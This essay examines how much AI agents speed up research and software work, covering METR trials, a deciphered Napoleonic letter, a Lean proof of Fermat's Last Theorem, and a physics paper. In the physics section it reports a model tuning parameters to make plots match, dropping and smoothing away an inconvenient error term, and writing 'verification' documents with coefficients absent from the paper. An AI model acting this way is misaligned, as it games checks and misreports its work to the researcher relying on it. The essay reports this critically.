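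Leaving out even a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer in a trial has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total for all ten by 47 percent, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves out the tenth, the trial would show no effect.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of these tasks. Others said that AI changed which tasks they attempted, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so the hours spent with and without AI did not always produce comparable work.

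Agents also made time harder to measure. While an agent worked on one task, developers often turned to another. If someone supervises two agents for two hours and reports two hours for each task, the records show four hours of work when the person did only two, so the trial understates the saving by two hours. The delegation formula depends on the person's attention, which timing each task no longer measures.

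METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for early 2026, states that newer models materially speed up developers but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. The full update was more cautious and called the data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

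This design avoids much of the selection problem, because nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses the task. Limiting active human time also deals with the problem of what people do while an agent runs. But the pilot compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working alone. It also covers only one task, which a program can score. Participants could time the script to see whether a change had helped, which is much quicker than checking a report on whether short texts lower a model's error.

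## What can one person now accomplish?

METR's pilot measured the average gain on jobs that fit into one working day. The four cases below are much larger jobs, in which one person directed agents that did nearly all of the hands-on work. Carter Church, an AI engineer, had a model decipher a letter from the Napoleonic Wars. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised a model as he would a graduate student. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, set dozens of agents to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. A researcher at the startup Mirendil directed the training of a new language model. Dashes mark missing figures.

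| | Brief | Duration | Cost | Human time | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | One prompt and one image | 6 hours | — | Some evenings | The text made sense; a specialist agreed |
| Physics paper | A plan of 102 tasks, then constant prompting | 2 weeks | About $560 in tokens (estimate) | 50–60 hours | Schwartz, helped by two other models |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The theorem, in one line | 11 days | Perhaps $2.7 million (estimate) | Occasional instructions | A proof checker and two other programs |
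| Mirendil's model | — | 3.5 months | Under $10 million | One researcher's work | The company's own tests |

### The cipher

Church gave GPT-6 Astra a single prompt and a picture of a coded letter from 1809, and had the solution six hours later, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. The letter uses two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters to give one of Napoleon's generals the positions of French and allied troops. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that decoding it could have taken weeks without digital tools, and that Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

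Church did not believe the result at first. He was persuaded because the message was coherent and fit the history, whereas a wrong key would almost certainly have produced nonsense. This reasoning depends on having enough text, since a handful of symbols could fit many different messages. He went over the solution for some evenings and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. A non-expert who reads the language could probably have recognized the right answer too, but could not have judged whether the details were historically plausible.

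### Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to rewrite a simplified version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code beyond the one-line goal. During the run, Peng occasionally told the agents which theorem to prioritize.

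People did much of their work earlier. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, the run succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, which Peng had built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others, so the agents can see what to prove next and work in parallel. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. The description "one researcher and 11 days" leaves out this earlier work and the small team at Anthropic that started the run.

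People did similar groundwork for Anthropic's C compiler, a two-week project that cost about $20,000. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests.

The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) describes a similar project that allows a rough cost estimate. The research organization Resolution translated a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka into Lean in a week, with 300 million output tokens, about $135,000 and about 30 interventions by a researcher. At the same cost per output token, the Fermat run would come to $2.7 million. The projects used different scaffolds and perhaps different models, so the true figure could easily be half or double that.

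**Almost anyone can rerun the check of the proof.** Lean accepted the proof, and Anthropic also checked it with two outside programs, one of which confirmed that the agents had proved the standard statement of the theorem and not something easier. Nobody has to read all 13 million lines, which would take a person more than two years at one second per line, 30 hours a week.

A non-expert still has to know which programs to trust. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem. Lean accepted it because of a bug that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, so someone who saw only Lean's check marks could not have told it apart from Anthropic's proof. Anthropic's proof does not depend on a single program's check, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has also reviewed it.

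Buzzard has a five-year grant to do the same job. He says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what this kind of translation can now achieve.

### The physics paper

Schwartz had no proof checker for his paper. The task was to correct the predicted distribution of the C-parameter, a number that describes the spray of debris from a particle collision, at a point where the usual approximations break down. He chose it because he was confident he could do the calculation himself. He first gave every leading model the whole task in a two-sentence brief, and they all failed.

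He then had three models draw up a detailed plan and worked through it with Claude Opus 4.5 in the last two weeks of December 2025. He gave only text instructions and never edited a file. After three days he had a professional-looking 20-page draft. When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors.

Some of the other faults were worse. The model had dropped one source of error from a plot of the prediction's uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. It wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. The central formula, on which everything else depended, was also wrong, because the model had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not see this right away and needed hours to confirm it. Once he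 told the model which part to derive again, it fixed the formula and recalculated what followed.

The division of labor was similar for routine tests. The model did not identify which ones to run, so Schwartz named them. It then ran each in about five minutes, whereas a student new to the test might take two weeks. Duraisamy (2026), an academic in another field, stresses that Schwartz directed the model himself rather than building an autonomous pipeline.

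A non-expert could not have checked this paper. Other models would have helped, but when Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, he found a few places where all three had missed terms. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones would be no easier for a non-expert to find.

Schwartz reports that the project took 110 drafts and 270 sessions. Its 36 million tokens would cost about $560 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices without caching. His 50 to 60 hours of work would cost $7,500 to $9,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, and calls the speedup tenfold. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, so the claim is consistent with his hours. The developers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about how much time AI saved them, but an error large enough to erase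 a tenfold gain seems unlikely.

Other physics projects are easier to check. Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* describes how a physicist named Shih had Claude do the hands-on work of a paper about simplifying equations. The training examples were scrambled equations, and Shih had recorded the steps to unscramble each one. A program can use recorded answers like these to score the method.

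### A model from one researcher and $10 million

To build Mirendil-Base, a language model for code, Mirendil's researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code, ran the experiments and worked out why some failed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that the $10 million limit covers the agents, data processing, early experiments and the final training run. The researcher worked about 600 hours, so computing cost up to $17,000 for each of those hours.

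The company measured how well five models predict code that people published after Mirendil-Base was trained. Mirendil-Base scored 0.222 bits per byte, behind Kimi K3 at 0.193 and ahead of three others at 0.242 to 0.247. The comparison is not quite even because two of the other models, including Kimi K3, had been through post-training, which can make a model worse at raw prediction. The test does not measure whether Mirendil-Base can write working software.

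Anyone with access to the models could repeat the measurement, but few people could have chosen the experiments. Mirendil's founders had worked on automating research at Anthropic, and the company had raised $200 million by June, as SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) reports. It announced another $1 billion in November, a few weeks after publishing this account. Investors in such a company want to hear that one person can do a team's work, so an outside test of the account would be especially useful.

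### With a few hundred dollars

Someone without a laboratory's budget can afford the tokens for a project like Schwartz's. Formal mathematics can be cheap too. Anthropic reports that some of its researchers produced a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal Claude Max subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The subscriptions launched at $100 and $200 a month, so the proof probably cost between $300 and $600. These researchers were not typical customers, but they worked through Prove2Me, which is open to others.

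Training a small language model is possible on a similar budget. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes how a few people trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model for $180 to $260, taking turns on one rented GPU at a time. That price covers only the computing, so it doesn't depend on who writes the code. The model beat comparable models on five of seven tests.

Sehgal let an agent run 50 unattended experiments on a desktop machine for about two cents of electricity, and 42 of them made the model worse. He points out that a model worth using would need 6,000 to 60,000 times as much training as each experiment. At the same rate, the electricity would cost $2 to $24, but if each experiment took one minute, training would take 4 to 42 days.

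These are all successes that someone chose to publish, so they show what is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. Schwartz is unusually open about his failures. He now runs four or five projects at once and says most of the ambitious problems he tries fail. Anthropic, which published both his account and its own, sells Claude models, so it has a reason to choose impressive examples. Church had no model to sell, but he picked a cipher whose solution was easy to recognize.

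### The limit on one person's output

Suppose each result takes *r* hours to check, and a person has 30 hours a week for checking. However many agents are running:

> results accepted per week ≤ 30 / *r*

If only a fraction *p* of the results are acceptable, the limit falls to 30 × *p* / *r*, because the person also spends time on the bad ones. In the short-texts example, a check took three hours and half of the reports were acceptable. If each agent writes one report a night, and the time for writing briefs is ignored, the week looks like this:

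| Agents | Reports written | Reports checked | Reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 700 | 10 | 5 |

Of the 100 agents, the second helps a little and the other 98 add nothing. Cutting the time to check a report from three hours to one would triple the limit to 15 reports, though producing that many would take more than two agents. More agents help only when something other than the person does most of the checking, as Lean did in the Fermat run.

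For a paper like Schwartz's, *r* is about 55 hours, so a person could accept roughly one every two weeks if every project succeeded. If only one in four succeeded, and each failure took half as much attention as a success, the rate would drop to about one every four and a half weeks. Schwartz says people ask why he isn't writing a paper every two weeks, and he answers that he sees no reason to and would rather try harder problems.

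### When other people do the checking

A person can get around the limit by sending out unchecked work, but then someone else has to spend the *r* hours. Mathematicians had this problem long before AI. Anthropic notes that a prize announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect attempts in the first year. Even though writing a wrong proof took effort then, rejecting them all at one hour each would have taken one person about 20 weeks.

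In METR's merge study, software maintainers accepted 68 percent of human-written changes, about 37 percent of agents' changes that passed the tests, and at most about 21 percent of all agents' changes. If each review takes 20 minutes, a maintainer spends 29 minutes per accepted human change, 54 minutes per accepted agent change if only those that passed the tests are reviewed, and at least about 95 minutes if nobody ran the tests first. Contributors can save maintainers a lot of time by running the tests before submitting, although agents' work still takes nearly twice as much reviewing per accepted change as human work. Reviewers for OpenAI's model-training contest had the same problem on a larger scale, with more than 2,000 submissions.

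Reviewers for new mathematics are harder to find. When Claude found a new result while working on the Riemann zeta function, it had subagents look for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for earlier versions, and proved the result again from scratch. It still recommended that a human number theorist validate the work. Two of Anthropic's own mathematicians then examined it, while a third employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. An amateur with the same result would have had to ask strangers for that help. Buzzard calls human checking of AI-written mathematics "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

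The Fermat proof is correct, but it would burden the volunteers who maintain Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. It is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and Anthropic acknowledges that the code is not in a form the maintainers would accept. The company released it separately, so nobody has to clean it up unless they want to build on it.

Tomokiyo is in a similar position with ciphers. AI has solved most of those on his list since mid-September, and people like Church turn to him to confirm their solutions. He is glad to see old problems solved, but according to The Straits Times he has mixed feelings about how easy it was, and a fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."
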